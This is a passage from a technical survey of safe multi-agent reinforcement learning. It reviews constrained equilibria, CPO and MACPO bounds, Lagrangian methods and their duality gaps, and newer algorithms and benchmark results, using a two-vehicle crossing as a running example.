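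Shared limits also make equilibria harder to compute. For two special classes of game, Singh and Hemachandra show that finding an equilibrium is equivalent to finding the minimum of a mathematical program. One class comes from *Constrained cost-coupled stochastic games with independent state processes* (Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues, 2008). Each player controls and observes only its own state, and the players affect one another only through their costs, a structure that suits wireless networks. With two players whose constraints do not depend on each other's strategies, the program reduces to a quadratic one, which known algorithms can solve in finitely many steps. This reduction fails when the constraints do depend on the other player's strategy. In 2012, Singh and Hemachandra knew of no such program for constrained games in general.

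Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium among many players with arbitrary goals, even without safety limits. Feng and colleagues describe two alternatives. One is to accept a correlated equilibrium, in which a common signal can coordinate the agents as a traffic light does. Chen, Ma and Zhou developed a method for learning one in constrained Markov games in 2022. The other is to study games whose rewards have more structure.

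### Learning by taking turns

In a Markov potential game, a single function Φ of the joint policy tracks every agent's incentives. If one agent changes its policy, its own return and Φ change by the same amount:

Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Jᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ).

A team with one shared reward satisfies this condition, with Φ equal to the team's return. Some games between agents with separate goals also satisfy it. In the crossing example, Φ can be *p* + *q*, because a change in *p* changes the first vehicle's reward and the sum by the same amount. Adding a safety limit on the joint policy gives a constrained Markov potential game.

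Alatur and colleagues prove that a feasible joint policy with the highest possible Φ is a constrained Nash equilibrium. But the agents usually do not know Φ, and the shared limit prevents them from dividing up the search. The Lagrangian method can return an unsafe policy in this setting. Alatur and colleagues therefore look for an equilibrium directly, with an algorithm called coordinate ascent.

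The agents start from a feasible joint policy. In each round, every agent computes its best feasible policy while the others' policies stay fixed, which makes the problem an ordinary CMDP with costs averaged as in the formula for c̃ᵢ. Only the agent that would gain the most changes its policy, and the procedure stops when no agent would gain more than ε/2. Each CMDP solution may fall short of the optimum by up to ε/2, so at the end no agent can improve its return by more than ε.

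Every accepted change raises Φ by more than ε/2. With *n* agents, *H* steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, Φ can rise by at most nH in total, so the procedure stops after at most 2nH/ε rounds.

Suppose both vehicles at the crossing begin by waiting. Each would gain 1 by always entering, so the algorithm picks one, say the first, and moves to (1, 0). The second vehicle can then enter 10 per cent of the time, and the process ends at (1, 0.1), the best outcome for the pair. If they begin at (0.3, 0.3) instead, one vehicle raises its probability of entering to 0.333 and the process stops with a total reward of 0.633. The algorithm is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but which one it reaches depends on the starting point.

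The algorithm needs this coordination because if both vehicles responded at once from (0, 0), they would move to (1, 1) and collide every time. It must also start from a feasible policy. If three vehicles share a limit on total collisions and all three always enter, no single vehicle can restore safety, because the other two still collide. For the same reason, Alatur and colleagues require every intermediate policy to stay fully within the limit. They warn that allowing even a small violation could leave the algorithm stuck at an unsafe policy.

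Finding a feasible starting policy can be hard. With a single constraint, the team can ignore rewards and look for the joint policy with the lowest cost. At least one such policy is deterministic, so it can be split into a fixed rule for each agent. At the crossing, each agent's rule is to wait. But the search covers joint actions, whose number grows exponentially with the number of agents.

When the agents do not know how the environment behaves, they must estimate it from data. If they can query a simulator for the outcome of any joint action in any state, the amount of data is, up to logarithmic factors, of the order of

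n |S| H⁸ Σ|Aᵢ| / (ε³ ζ²),

where |S| is the number of states and |Aᵢ| the number of actions open to agent *i*. Action counts enter as a sum, so ten vehicles with two actions each contribute 20 and not 1,024. The Slater constant ζ measures the slack that an agent can always secure, whatever the others do. If the agents must instead explore by acting, without breaking the limit along the way, the figure becomes

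n |S|² H¹⁰ Σ|Aᵢ| / (ε⁵ c²).

In this case, each agent must also have a policy available at its turn that stays below the limit by a margin *c*. Halving ε multiplies the data required by 8 under the first bound and by 32 under the second. Doubling the episode length multiplies it by 256 and 1,024, respectively.

Both bounds require ζ to be positive, so they do not apply to the three vehicles with a shared limit on all collisions, since two of the vehicles can always break that limit on their own. For such a team, Alatur and colleagues' guarantee applies only when the agents already know the environment.

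Their experiments also use known environments. In one, two agents cross a sixteen-cell grid to reach a target and collide if they occupy the same cell on the way. The limit on the expected number of collisions is 0.1. The algorithm found policies in which one agent always takes the same route and the other randomises, so that they collide once with probability 0.1. This resembles the pair (1, 0.1) at the crossing. A second experiment has eight agents that incur a cost when more than half of them choose the same action. It is a weaker test of safety because, as the paper describes the game, the cost can arise only at the first step and only in a state where the agents start half the time, so no policy could exceed the limit of 0.5.

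### Learning without taking turns

Companies competing in a market will not pause to let a rival optimise, so Jordan and colleagues designed an algorithm that lets all agents in a constrained Markov potential game learn at the same time. Each agent observes the state, its own action and reward, and the common cost, but not the other agents' actions.

From the current joint policy πₜ, the next one should improve Φ while satisfying

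J_c(π) + ‖π − πₜ‖² / (2η) + β ≤ d,

where ‖π − πₜ‖ is the distance between the two policies, η is a step size and β is a small safety margin. A larger move must therefore leave more room below the limit. A similar distance penalty applies to Φ. With a small enough η, these terms make both the objective and the constraint convex near the current policy, which removes the difficulty that arose halfway between (0.1, 1) and (1, 0.1).

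The agents solve this problem approximately with a rule that each can follow alone. If the estimated team cost is within the limit, an agent adjusts its policy to increase its own reward. Otherwise, it adjusts its policy to reduce the team cost. The allowance for small violations shrinks to zero over successive steps.

The algorithm takes about ε⁻⁷ samples to reach an approximate equilibrium. It needs ε⁻² rounds, each with ε⁻³ small steps, and each step uses ε⁻² episodes to estimate whether the team is within its limit. Jordan and colleagues compare this with the best earlier results for potential games:

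| How the agents learn | No safety limit | Shared safety limit |
|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | ε⁻³ | ε⁻⁵ |
| Independently | ε⁻⁵ | ε⁻⁷ |

In both rows, the safety limit adds a factor of ε⁻², and whether better algorithms could remove this factor is left open. When agents take turns, safe exploration seems to account for much of the difference, because Alatur and colleagues' bound for learning with a simulator is also of order ε⁻³.

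Independent learning still requires a safe initial joint policy, strictly below the limit, and a further Slater condition must guarantee some minimum slack in every round. The agents are also not entirely independent, because they must all run the same algorithm and, at the end of each round, keep the policy from the same randomly chosen step. The theorem guarantees only that one of the joint policies produced along the way is an approximate equilibrium on average, and it does not identify which one.

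Jordan and colleagues tested the algorithm on groups of two, four and eight factories that choose between clean and dirty production, and on a market for small electricity producers. It converged in both games and approximately satisfied the limits. However, the cost in both is a sum of separate contributions, such as the units of electricity that each producer sells, so the experiments do not test collisions, which the theory also covers.

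Feng and colleagues return to the Lagrangian method for the same kind of game. Their algorithm finds an equilibrium for the current Lagrange multiplier on the shared constraint, updates the multiplier and repeats. They claim that the method is sound under a Slater condition, but the counterexample by Alatur and colleagues also satisfies that condition.

### Limits that must hold at every step

All these algorithms limit an expected total. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) instead requires safety in every state the agents visit. It considers teams with a shared reward, finitely many states and actions, and no randomness in the environment.

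A function h(x) is zero or more when state *x* is safe. Being safe now is not enough, since a fast vehicle one metre from an obstacle has not crashed but can no longer stop. The algorithm therefore has to find the states from which the team can stay safe indefinitely. For a joint policy and a starting state *x*, Li and Azizan define the safety value

V(x) = the smallest value of γₕᵗ⁺¹ h(xₜ) over all future times *t*,

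with γₕ between 0 and 1. If V(x) is zero or more, the policy never reaches an unsafe state from *x*.

Each agent learns two policies. The first serves only to keep the team safe, and the agents improve theirs one after another to raise V. The resulting safe region determines which actions they may take in each state. The agents use the second policy to maximise the team's reward with only those actions while inside the region, and to reduce violations while outside it. This replaces a limit on outcomes with a list of permitted actions, which an agent can follow once it knows what the others are doing.

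The method needs no feasible starting policy, because it finds the safe region itself. The agents must update in sequence, and the method converges to a generalised Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can improve the outcome by changing only its own policy. The safe region it finds may therefore be smaller than necessary. For example, two robots carrying a beam towards a wall could avoid it by both turning left or both turning right, but if only one turns, they drop the beam, so neither learns to turn. The proof applies to the finite setting. For larger problems, Li and Azizan approximate the method with neural networks and report higher rewards and fewer violations than earlier algorithms on safe MARL benchmarks.

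*Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* (2025) also turns limits on accumulated cost into restrictions on the available actions, then finds equilibria by solving a series of linear programs. It rounds the costs to keep the computing time polynomial, so the equilibria satisfy the limits only approximately.

### Constraints written in ordinary language

Somebody has to write a cost function before any of these algorithms can run. This is laborious for a rule such as "yield to vehicles merging from the right", and it has to be done again when the rule changes. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents a method called SMALL that derives the cost from the text of the rule.

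A language model first condenses the instruction to one clear sentence. A smaller model, fine-tuned to place rules with similar meanings close together, turns the sentence into a vector. Hand-written software converts each agent's observations into a written description, which the same smaller model turns into a vector. Another language model determines whether the agent is breaking the rule. The cost is zero if it detects no violation, and otherwise increases with how closely the situation matches the rule. SMALL adds up the agents' costs and subtracts the total, multiplied by a Lagrange multiplier, from the team's reward. The agents never receive the true number of violations during training.

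Wang and colleagues built three sets of test tasks: a grid, a space with simulated robots, and a motorway on which five learning vehicles share the road with five others under rules from the UK Highway Code. They give detailed figures for two four-legged robots on an easy course, averaged over three runs:

| Method | Reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| HAPPO, a standard MARL algorithm | 12.5 | 22.4 |
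| SMALL with HAPPO | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| The same, with the rule replaced by random numbers | 13.9 | 34.5 |
| The same, without the yes-or-no check | 5.1 | 4.8 |

SMALL cut violations by about three-quarters and reward by 7 per cent. The improvement seems to come from the content of the rule, since violations rose above the baseline when the agents received a meaningless rule (third row). Without the yes-or-no check, the agents became so cautious that they earned less than half the reward. On the motorway, SMALL also reduced violations, but rewards were 10 to 15 per cent lower in some cases.

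The baseline received the rule as an input but had no incentive to obey it, and Wang and colleagues did not compare SMALL with MACPO or another safe algorithm that uses numerical costs. The experiments therefore show that the predicted costs are useful, but not that they work as well as hand-written ones. Wang and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and some violations remained.

SMALL also does not solve the problem of dividing a joint constraint among agents. It evaluates each agent using that agent's own description of its surroundings, then adds up the results. This can work for a collision, which both robots can see coming, although one collision may be counted twice. It works less well for a rule such as "no more than three robots in the loading bay" if no robot can see the whole bay. The test tasks mostly involve hazards near one agent or collisions between two, and Wang and colleagues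 leave formation rules, shared resource limits and traffic-flow rules for whole teams to future work.

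## Staying safe while the other agents are also learning

An agent that shares a safety limit with other agents has to judge its own policy by how they have behaved so far, and that evidence goes out of date while they are still learning. Researchers call this non-stationarity because each agent's effective environment changes as the others change their policies, even though the rules of the environment stay the same. As Jordan and colleagues explain, an agent faces an ordinary CMDP when the other agents' policies are fixed, but not when they are all learning at once.

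Suppose both vehicles at the crossing enter with probability 0.2. They collide with probability 0.04, which is within the limit of 0.10. Each vehicle can observe how often the other enters and calculate that it could raise its own probability of entering to 0.5, which would bring the collision probability to exactly 0.10. This is correct if only one vehicle changes, but if both do, the collision probability rises to 0.25.

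Repeating the process does not help. With the other vehicle at 0.5, each finds that its safe maximum is 0.2, so both drop back to 0.2. In the next round both return to 0.5, so they break the limit every second round indefinitely.

Taking turns avoids this. The vehicle that moves first rises to 0.5, which leaves no slack, so the other must stay at 0.2. The pair is safe, but only the first vehicle gains. That hardly matters if the vehicles share a reward, but rivals would both want to go first.

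Non-stationarity harms safety more directly than it affects reward. At the crossing, each vehicle's reward is its own entry probability, so the other vehicle's learning changes only the risk. In other tasks, a team can make up for a bad round of training later, but it cannot undo a collision. The best feasible policy also often leaves no margin below the safety limit. At (0.5, 0.2), the second vehicle breaks the limit if it raises its probability by 0.01.

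Smaller steps reduce the problem. If both vehicles raise their probability from 0.2 by *x*, the collision probability becomes

(0.2 + x)² = 0.04 + 0.2x + 0.2x + x².

A vehicle that assumes the other will not change counts only one of the two 0.2x terms. The vehicles could instead divide the slack of 0.06 equally, so that each may add 0.03 to the collision probability. Each vehicle would then raise its own probability by 0.15, to 0.35, and the collision probability would be 0.1225, still over the limit because neither vehicle counted x². With a step of 0.01, x² is 0.0001, while the other two terms together add 0.004. A team that learns simultaneously therefore needs to share the slack and take small steps.

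### Constrained policy optimisation for one agent

The best-known safe multi-agent method that limits its steps in this way grew out of a single-agent method, constrained policy optimisation (CPO). CPO, introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), predicts the cost of each new policy before running it, to keep costs close to the limit throughout training. The prediction uses data from the current policy π, but the new policy π′ may visit different states.

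The exact change in cost is

J_c(π′) − J_c(π) = E[ A_c(s, a) ] / (1 − γ),

where the average is over the states that π′ visits and the actions it takes there. The cost advantage A_c(s, a) is the extra future cost of taking action *a* in state *s* once, compared with following π throughout. CPO replaces the states that π′ would visit with those that π has already visited. The result is called the cost surrogate, and the agent can estimate it from existing data.

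The surrogate is accurate only if π′ is close to π. CPO measures the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they diverge. The average divergence over the visited states may not exceed a small number δ, and the policies that meet this condition form the trust region. In each update, CPO looks for the policy in the trust region that has the best estimated reward and an estimated cost within the limit *d*. Achiam and colleagues prove that the true cost of the new policy then satisfies

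J_c(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest size, in any state, of the average cost advantage under the new policy.

Halving the possible excess requires cutting the trust region's δ to a quarter. The bound is also very loose when the agent looks far ahead. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the possible excess is 1,400 times ε. Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update that keeps the cost under *d* if the first policy is feasible. This update adds a penalty to the estimated cost based on distance from the current policy, but they set it aside because its steps would be too small in practice.

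The working version of CPO approximates further by treating reward and cost as linear near the current policy. It then shortens the step until the estimates from its data satisfy the cost limit. If the policy has become infeasible, the next update only lowers the cost. CPO also recalculates its Lagrange multipliers from scratch at each update, which avoids the delay of adjusting them gradually.

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots that ran in circles or collected objects. CPO held the cost close to the limit, while a gradually adjusted multiplier often over- or under-corrected. In one task, the cost under that multiplier jumped after about 350 rounds, when a four-legged robot learned to run. Single-agent researchers still build on CPO. For example, *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the same trust region and surrogates.

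### Where the proof assumes a fixed environment

The proof of CPO's bound compares the states that two policies visit. Under policy π, the probability of moving from state *s* to state *s′* is

P_π(s′ | s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) π(a | s),

with the sum over all actions. Achiam and colleagues use the same transition probabilities P before and after the update. Any difference between P_π and P_π′ must therefore come from the agent's own change of policy, which the trust region limits.

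This step fails when a second agent is learning. The transition probabilities that the first agent experiences are an average over the second agent's policy:

P(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) π₂(a₂ | s).

They change whenever π₂ changes, and so does any cost that depends on a₂. The first agent's trust region does not limit either effect.

The crossing shows this clearly because each encounter is a single decision, so γ and the excess in CPO's bound are both 0. A vehicle that runs CPO against a fixed partner therefore never exceeds the limit. When both vehicles run CPO at once, starting from 0.2 with δ = 0.01, they rise to about 0.258 and then to 0.322, where the collision probability is 0.104. They then alternate between 0.311 and 0.322, just inside and just outside the limit. The trust region reduces the worst excess from 0.15 to less than 0.004 but does not remove it.

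### Multi-agent constrained policy optimisation

In 2021, Gu, Grudzien Kuba and colleagues introduced MACPO, which extends CPO to teams of agents that share one reward but each have their own costs and limits. The journal version, *Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-robot control*, appeared in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023.

MACPO divides the task of improving the team's reward among the agents by splitting up the advantage of a joint action:

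A(s, a₁, …, aₙ) = A₁(s, a₁) + A₂(s, a₁, a₂) + … + Aₙ(s, a₁, …, aₙ).

Each term in the decomposition is the gain from one more agent's action, given the actions of the agents before it. For example, suppose two vehicles earn a team reward of 1 when exactly one of them enters, and each enters half the time, so the average reward is 0.5. If the first vehicle enters, the expected reward is still 0.5, so its term is 0. If the second then enters too, the expected reward falls to 0, so its term is −0.5. The terms add up to −0.5, the difference between the reward when both enter and the average. The decomposition is exact for any team reward.

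The agents update one after another in an order drawn at random each round. Each improves its own term, given the new policies of the agents before it. All the agents use the same batch of data, so a later agent accounts for earlier updates by weighting the data. The weight is the product, over the earlier agents, of the ratio of the new to the old probability of each agent's action. If each ratio lies between 0.8 and 1.2, the product for ten agents can be anywhere from about 0.11 to 6.2, which makes estimates noisy in large teams.

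For safety, Gu, Kuba and colleagues give a bound on each agent's cost. Write Cᵢ(π) for the expected total cost of agent *i*, π for the old joint policy and π′ for the new one. The bound is

Cᵢ(π′) ≤ Cᵢ(π) + Lᵢ(πᵢ′) + νᵢ Σ D(πₕ, πₕ′), with νᵢ = 4γ max|Aᵢ| / (1 − γ)².

Lᵢ is the cost surrogate for agent *i*'s own policy change, and max|Aᵢ| is the largest absolute value of its cost advantages. D is the KL divergence between the old and new policies in the state where they differ most. The sum runs over all agents, so each agent's policy change leaves every agent less room under its cost limits.

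An agent that is about to update must therefore leave room under every other agent's limit. For each other agent, the procedure subtracts what earlier updates have used from the remaining slack, then divides by that agent's ν. The smallest of these results is the largest divergence allowed.

The permitted policy changes are tiny. With γ = 0.99 and a largest cost advantage of 1, ν is 39,600. A slack of 1 then allows a total divergence of about 0.000025, enough to raise a vehicle's entry probability from 0.2 to about 0.203. If two agents are at their limits, no agent on the team can change its policy, even if a coordinated change would benefit everyone.

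Gu, Kuba and colleagues use these pieces to derive the theorem behind MACPO's reward and safety guarantees. The theorem applies to teams that start from a feasible policy and follow the exact procedure.

### An omission in the cost bound

The cost bound in the 2021 paper leaves out how changes in other agents' policies affect an agent's cost, which is central to safety in teams. For example, a moving car may hit a parked car. Nothing the parked car does changes its risk, so its cost advantages are all zero, and so are Lᵢ and νᵢ. The bound therefore implies that the parked car's expected cost cannot rise, but it does rise if the moving car starts to drive more recklessly.

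The proof wrongly uses a cost advantage that averages over the other agents' old policies, although the new cost depends on their new ones. The KL terms cannot make up the difference, because for small policy changes they shrink with the square of the change, while the harm to another agent can be proportional to the change. The proof therefore does not establish the safety half of the theorem when one agent's actions affect another's later costs.

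A corrected bound would include each agent's direct effect on the other agents' costs. Some later work moves in this direction. Zheng and colleagues describe a version of MACPO for a shared cost in which each agent's reward and cost estimates both account for earlier updates. They also point to IsCPO, which Okawa and colleagues published in 2023. Its agents update in random order and pass information along, so later agents can account for earlier agents' effects on a global cost.

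### The algorithm that runs

Finding the largest KL divergence over all states is intractable, so the neural-network version of MACPO limits the average divergence to a fixed δ, as CPO does. It requires only that an agent's current cost, plus the surrogate for its own change, stay within that agent's limit. It drops the sum over all agents' changes and the step limit based on the other agents' slack.

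As a result, later agents in the published pseudocode correct their reward estimates for earlier agents' updates but estimate costs from data gathered under the old joint policy. At the crossing, the second vehicle to update would still assume that the first enters 20 per cent of the time. Only a small δ would keep the overshoot small.

The original experiments also started from unsafe policies, so the theorem would not have applied to them even if the algorithm had followed the exact procedure.

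### MAPPO-Lagrangian

MAPPO-Lagrangian, from the same paper, adds safety constraints to MAPPO, a widely used MARL algorithm. Each agent maximises the reward advantage minus its cost advantages, with each cost advantage multiplied by a Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm clips the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities instead of enforcing a trust region, so pushing the ratio further outside a narrow band around 1 brings no additional gain.

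The agents again update in sequence. In the pseudocode, an agent's multipliers start from zero at each update, and the algorithm then alternates between adjusting the policy and adjusting the multipliers. In the original experiments, it alternated five times per update. Gu, Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that five steps can be too few early in training and suggest using more where necessary.

MAPPO-Lagrangian takes less computation than MACPO because it uses only first derivatives. MACPO also uses information about second derivatives. The number of entries in the full matrix of second derivatives is the square of the number of parameters, so a network with 10,000 parameters has a matrix with 100 million entries. According to the 2022 review by Gu and colleagues, MAPPO-Lagrangian is also less sensitive than other Lagrangian methods to the starting values of its multipliers, because the multipliers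 are adaptive.

### The original experiments

In the 2021 experiments, different agents controlled different parts of simulated robots. The robots included a four-legged ant, a longer ant made of several segments, and a two-legged runner called a half-cheetah. Each of these had three versions, which divided control among the agents differently. In another task, two robot arms had to fit a peg into a hole. The agents incurred costs when the robots came too close to walls or other hazards.

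The baselines were MAPPO, IPPO and HAPPO, three algorithms without safety limits. Over five runs per task, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian reduced costs to zero on the walking tasks and almost to zero on the peg task, while the baselines kept violating the limits. MACPO's costs fell more steadily, but MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward and even beat ordinary MAPPO on the ant tasks. Neither earned more than HAPPO on any task.

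These results showed that neural-network agents could learn to respect limits on difficult control tasks. They did not show that MACPO or MAPPO-Lagrangian was better than other safe methods, because both were compared only with methods that did not account for safety. The walking tasks also differed from the crossing because the agents were parts of one body that had to avoid fixed hazards, and they could not collide as separate vehicles can.

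### Newer methods

In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues compared both algorithms with SafeDiSTL on tasks with a shared cost. In one task, three agents push a package around obstacles to a goal. SafeDiSTL tracks the worst violation so far in each episode. Whenever that maximum rises, SafeDiSTL divides the increase among the agents according to how strongly each agent's action at that moment influenced the team's safety margin. It computes these influences by differentiating through a model of the physics. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the package reached the goal without touching an obstacle, averaged over six training runs.

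| Method | One obstacle | Two obstacles | Three obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDiSTL | 35.6 | 16.2 | 3.5 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 7.0 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| MAPPO, no safety limit | 8.8 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| MACPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With one obstacle, MACPO never reached the goal and kept the package clear of the obstacle in 9 per cent of episodes, about the same as MAPPO without a cost limit. MACPO's near-zero costs in 2021 did not carry over to this task, in which separate agents share responsibility for one object. MAPPO-Lagrangian kept the package clear in 33 per cent of episodes, and SafeDiSTL in 82 per cent.

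The gap was smaller on a traffic task in which six agents controlled the flow of vehicles into a city centre. All three safe methods almost eliminated overloading, but SafeDiSTL completed 50 per cent more trips than MACPO and 68 per cent more than MAPPO-Lagrangian. On a navigation task where four agents had to stay in communication range, MAPPO-Lagrangian met the limit in 57 per cent of episodes and SafeDiSTL in 55 per cent.

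Some of SafeDiSTL's lead may come from using a cost based on increases in the worst violation, while the other methods received a cost at every step. SafeDiSTL also needs a differentiable physics model, which may be hard to obtain for tasks with a lot of physical contact.

*Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026), another method that earns more reward, relies on communication. Each agent predicts whether it will soon incur a cost. When the predicted risk is high, the agent posts a short message on a shared board, summarising its situation and intentions and signalling whether it will yield. The other agents read the most relevant messages before they act, so they have some warning of what their teammates are about to do and need not rely only on past behaviour.

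The next table gives averages for the tasks where robots must move quickly without exceeding a cost limit. Feasible return is the highest reward among the evaluated policies that met the limit.

| Method | Feasible return | Peak cost during training | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co2PO | 1,709 | 231 | 12.3 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1,593 | 2 | 1.5 |
| MACPO | 738 | 79 | 6.9 |
| MAPPO, no safety limit | 866 | 855 | 525 |

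Co2PO's feasible return was 7 per cent higher than MAPPO-Lagrangian's, but its peak cost during training was more than 100 times as high. Patel and Truong describe the early violations as a deliberate way to let the agents explore more. Such violations are acceptable in a simulator, but for robots that must be safe while they learn, the results on these tasks strongly favour MAPPO-Lagrangian, which dates from 2021.

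Patel and Truong also report that Co2PO had a higher feasible return than MAPPO-Lagrangian on tasks in which agents navigate to several goals. However, they write that no method met the cost limit on any of these tasks, in which case none had a feasible return to report. These figures are therefore not evidence that Co2PO is better.

### Teammates that fail, join or leave

A team can become unsafe even after every agent has stopped learning. Suppose two vehicles have each learned to enter with probability 0.316, which puts the collision probability right at the limit of 0.10. If one of them malfunctions and always enters, the collision probability rises to 0.316. If instead a third vehicle arrives with the same policy, the probability that at least two enter together is 0.24.

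Preparing for the worst case gives up most of the reward. To stay within the limit even if either vehicle might always enter, both would have to keep their probabilities of entering at or below 0.10. Their total reward would then be at most 0.2, compared with 1.1 for the best pair. Preparing for rare failures reduces the reward much less. If one vehicle always enters and the second malfunctions 5 per cent of the time, the second can stay within the limit by lowering its planned probability from 0.10 to about 0.053.

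Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, train teams to cope with occasional failures. They note that single-agent researchers have studied faults extensively, while the theory of malfunctions in teams remains underexplored. Their method, MARTA, adds two learners during training. The Switcher chooses which agent malfunctions and when, and the Adversary controls the faulty agent, either at random or to do the most damage. The Switcher receives a fixed penalty for each malfunction, so it learns to cause them only where they do serious harm. In a traffic simulation, it concentrated them at junctions and entry and exit points.

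The fixed cost of causing a malfunction determines how cautious the team becomes. If the cost is zero, the Switcher can cause malfunctions everywhere, and the team learns to be excessively careful. If it is high, the team prepares only for the most damaging ones. Mguni and colleagues prove that learning converges when the agents store values in a table or use a linear approximation, but the proof does not extend to neural networks.

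In experiments, MARTA improved final performance by up to 117 per cent in StarCraft battles, 45 per cent in a foraging task and 21 per cent in a game of tag. It also lowered failure rates when the faults in testing differed from those in training. These results show that a team can learn to perform better when a member malfunctions, but not that it can stay within a safety limit, because the model has no cost threshold.

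MARTA also assumes a fixed number of agents, as do the experiments with MACPO, SafeDiSTL and Co2PO described above, so none of them tests what happens when agents join or leave. Losing an agent can be as dangerous as gaining one. In the SafeDiSTL navigation task, agents must form a connected chain with no link longer than about 3.3 metres. If three agents stand in a line, 3 metres apart, and the middle one leaves, the other two are 6 metres apart and the team breaks the limit even though neither has moved.

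## Why the standard Lagrangian method loses its guarantee

MAPPO-Lagrangian, SafeDiSTL and SMALL all penalize the team for violating safety constraints and adjust the weight of the penalty during training. *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already applied this approach to cooperative teams. A theorem justifies the method for a single agent, but it does not extend to agents that choose their actions independently. With such agents, the method can produce unsafe policies no matter how long it runs.

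### Why prices work for one agent

The single-agent theorem describes a policy by how the agent spends its time. The occupancy measure of a policy π is

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state *s* taking action *a*. The shares add up to 1, and the expected return is a weighted sum of them:

J(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ).

The expected cost has the same form, with *c* in place of *r*, so both totals are linear in ρ. The conditions on ρ are linear too. No share can be negative, and the time spent in each state must match the rate at which the agent starts there or arrives from other states. A CMDP is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

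Linearity also means that policies can be blended. The midpoint between two policies' occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of a third policy, whose return and cost are halfway between theirs. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* bases its proof on this fact. Blending the best policies for two different cost limits gives a policy that meets the limit halfway between them, so a plot of the best achievable return against the cost limit never falls below a straight line joining two of its points. If rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly within the limits, this shape guarantees that the duality gap is zero.

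To see what the gap measures, let D(λ) be the highest value of J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d) over all policies. A feasible policy has J_c(π) ≤ d, so D(λ) is never lower than the best feasible return. The duality gap is the distance that remains at the price where D is lowest. For a single vehicle at the crossing, whose limit is 0.5*p* ≤ 0.10,

D(λ) = 0.1λ + max(0, 1 − 0.5λ).

This falls from 1 at λ = 0 to 0.2 at λ = 2 and then rises. The best feasible reward is also 0.2, so there is no gap.

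The theorem justifies adjusting λ because D is convex in λ, so every local minimum is global, and the usual updates move λ downhill on D. With no duality gap, the minimum value of D equals the best safe return. Several policies may tie at the minimizing λ, as every value of *p* does at λ = 2, and learning may keep switching among them. But the average of their occupancy measures is itself the occupancy measure of a policy that the agent could follow.

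Neural networks weaken this result only slightly. If a network can match any policy to within ε in every state, the occupancy measures of the policy and the network's approximation differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε when γ is 0.99.

A single agent can lose the guarantee if it has to prepare for the worst of several possible environments. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) describes a case in which the reward and the constraint depend on different transition probabilities, so one occupancy measure no longer determines both totals.

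### What independent choices add

Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, rewrite the team's problem in terms of occupancy measures over joint actions. The reward, the safety limits and the conditions on time spent in each state remain linear. But the agents' choices must also be independent, which for two agents means

ρ(s, a₁, a₂) × ρ(s) = ρ(s, a₁) × ρ(s, a₂).

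Here ρ(s) is the share of time spent in state *s*, and ρ(s, a₁) is the share in which the first agent takes action a₁ there, whatever the second does. At the crossing, the condition reduces to the product condition given earlier for the four combinations of entering and waiting. Each side multiplies unknowns together, so the condition is quadratic, and the set of occupancy measures that satisfy it is not convex.

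Without safety limits, some optimal policy always satisfies this condition. A linear program always has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible region, and the corners here are policies that take one fixed joint action in each state. Independent agents can follow such a policy because each takes its own part of the joint action. Standard planning methods find an optimal one in time polynomial in the number of states and joint actions. With safety limits but only one agent, the problem is the ordinary linear program.

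A safety limit cuts the feasible region and creates new corners, where the best policy chooses at random among several joint actions. Agents that act independently often cannot reproduce this mixture. Chen and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for problems that combine linear and quadratic equations of this kind, and they cite a 1987 paper by Murty and Kabadi to suggest that the class is probably NP-complete. They do not prove that safe team problems in particular are that hard.

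### Two robots and two loading bays

The paper's main example has two agents, two actions and a single state. To make it concrete, picture two robots that can lift a crate only together. At each step, each robot goes to bay A or bay B, and the team earns 1 if they choose the same bay. Each bay also needs a minimum amount of service. The robots choose bay A with probabilities *p* and *q*, and γ is 1/2, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth 2 in total. The problem is to

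maximise 2pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q)

subject to 2pq ≥ 1/8 and 2(1 − p)(1 − q) ≥ 1/8.

For independent robots, the square roots of *pq* and (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) add up to at most 1, and to exactly 1 when *p* = *q*. The limits require each root to be at least 1/4, so neither can exceed 3/4. The reward, 2[*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)], is largest when the roots are as far apart as the limits allow, with one at 3/4 and the other at 1/4. This happens at *p* = *q* = 3/4 or *p* = *q* = 1/4, and gives a reward of 2 × (9/16 + 1/16) = 5/4.

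The Lagrangian method offers the robots a bonus for serving each bay, at prices λ_A and λ_B. For any fixed prices, their best response is always to meet at the bay with the higher bonus. The dual function is

D(λ_A, λ_B) = 2 + 2 max(λ_A, λ_B) − (λ_A + λ_B)/8.

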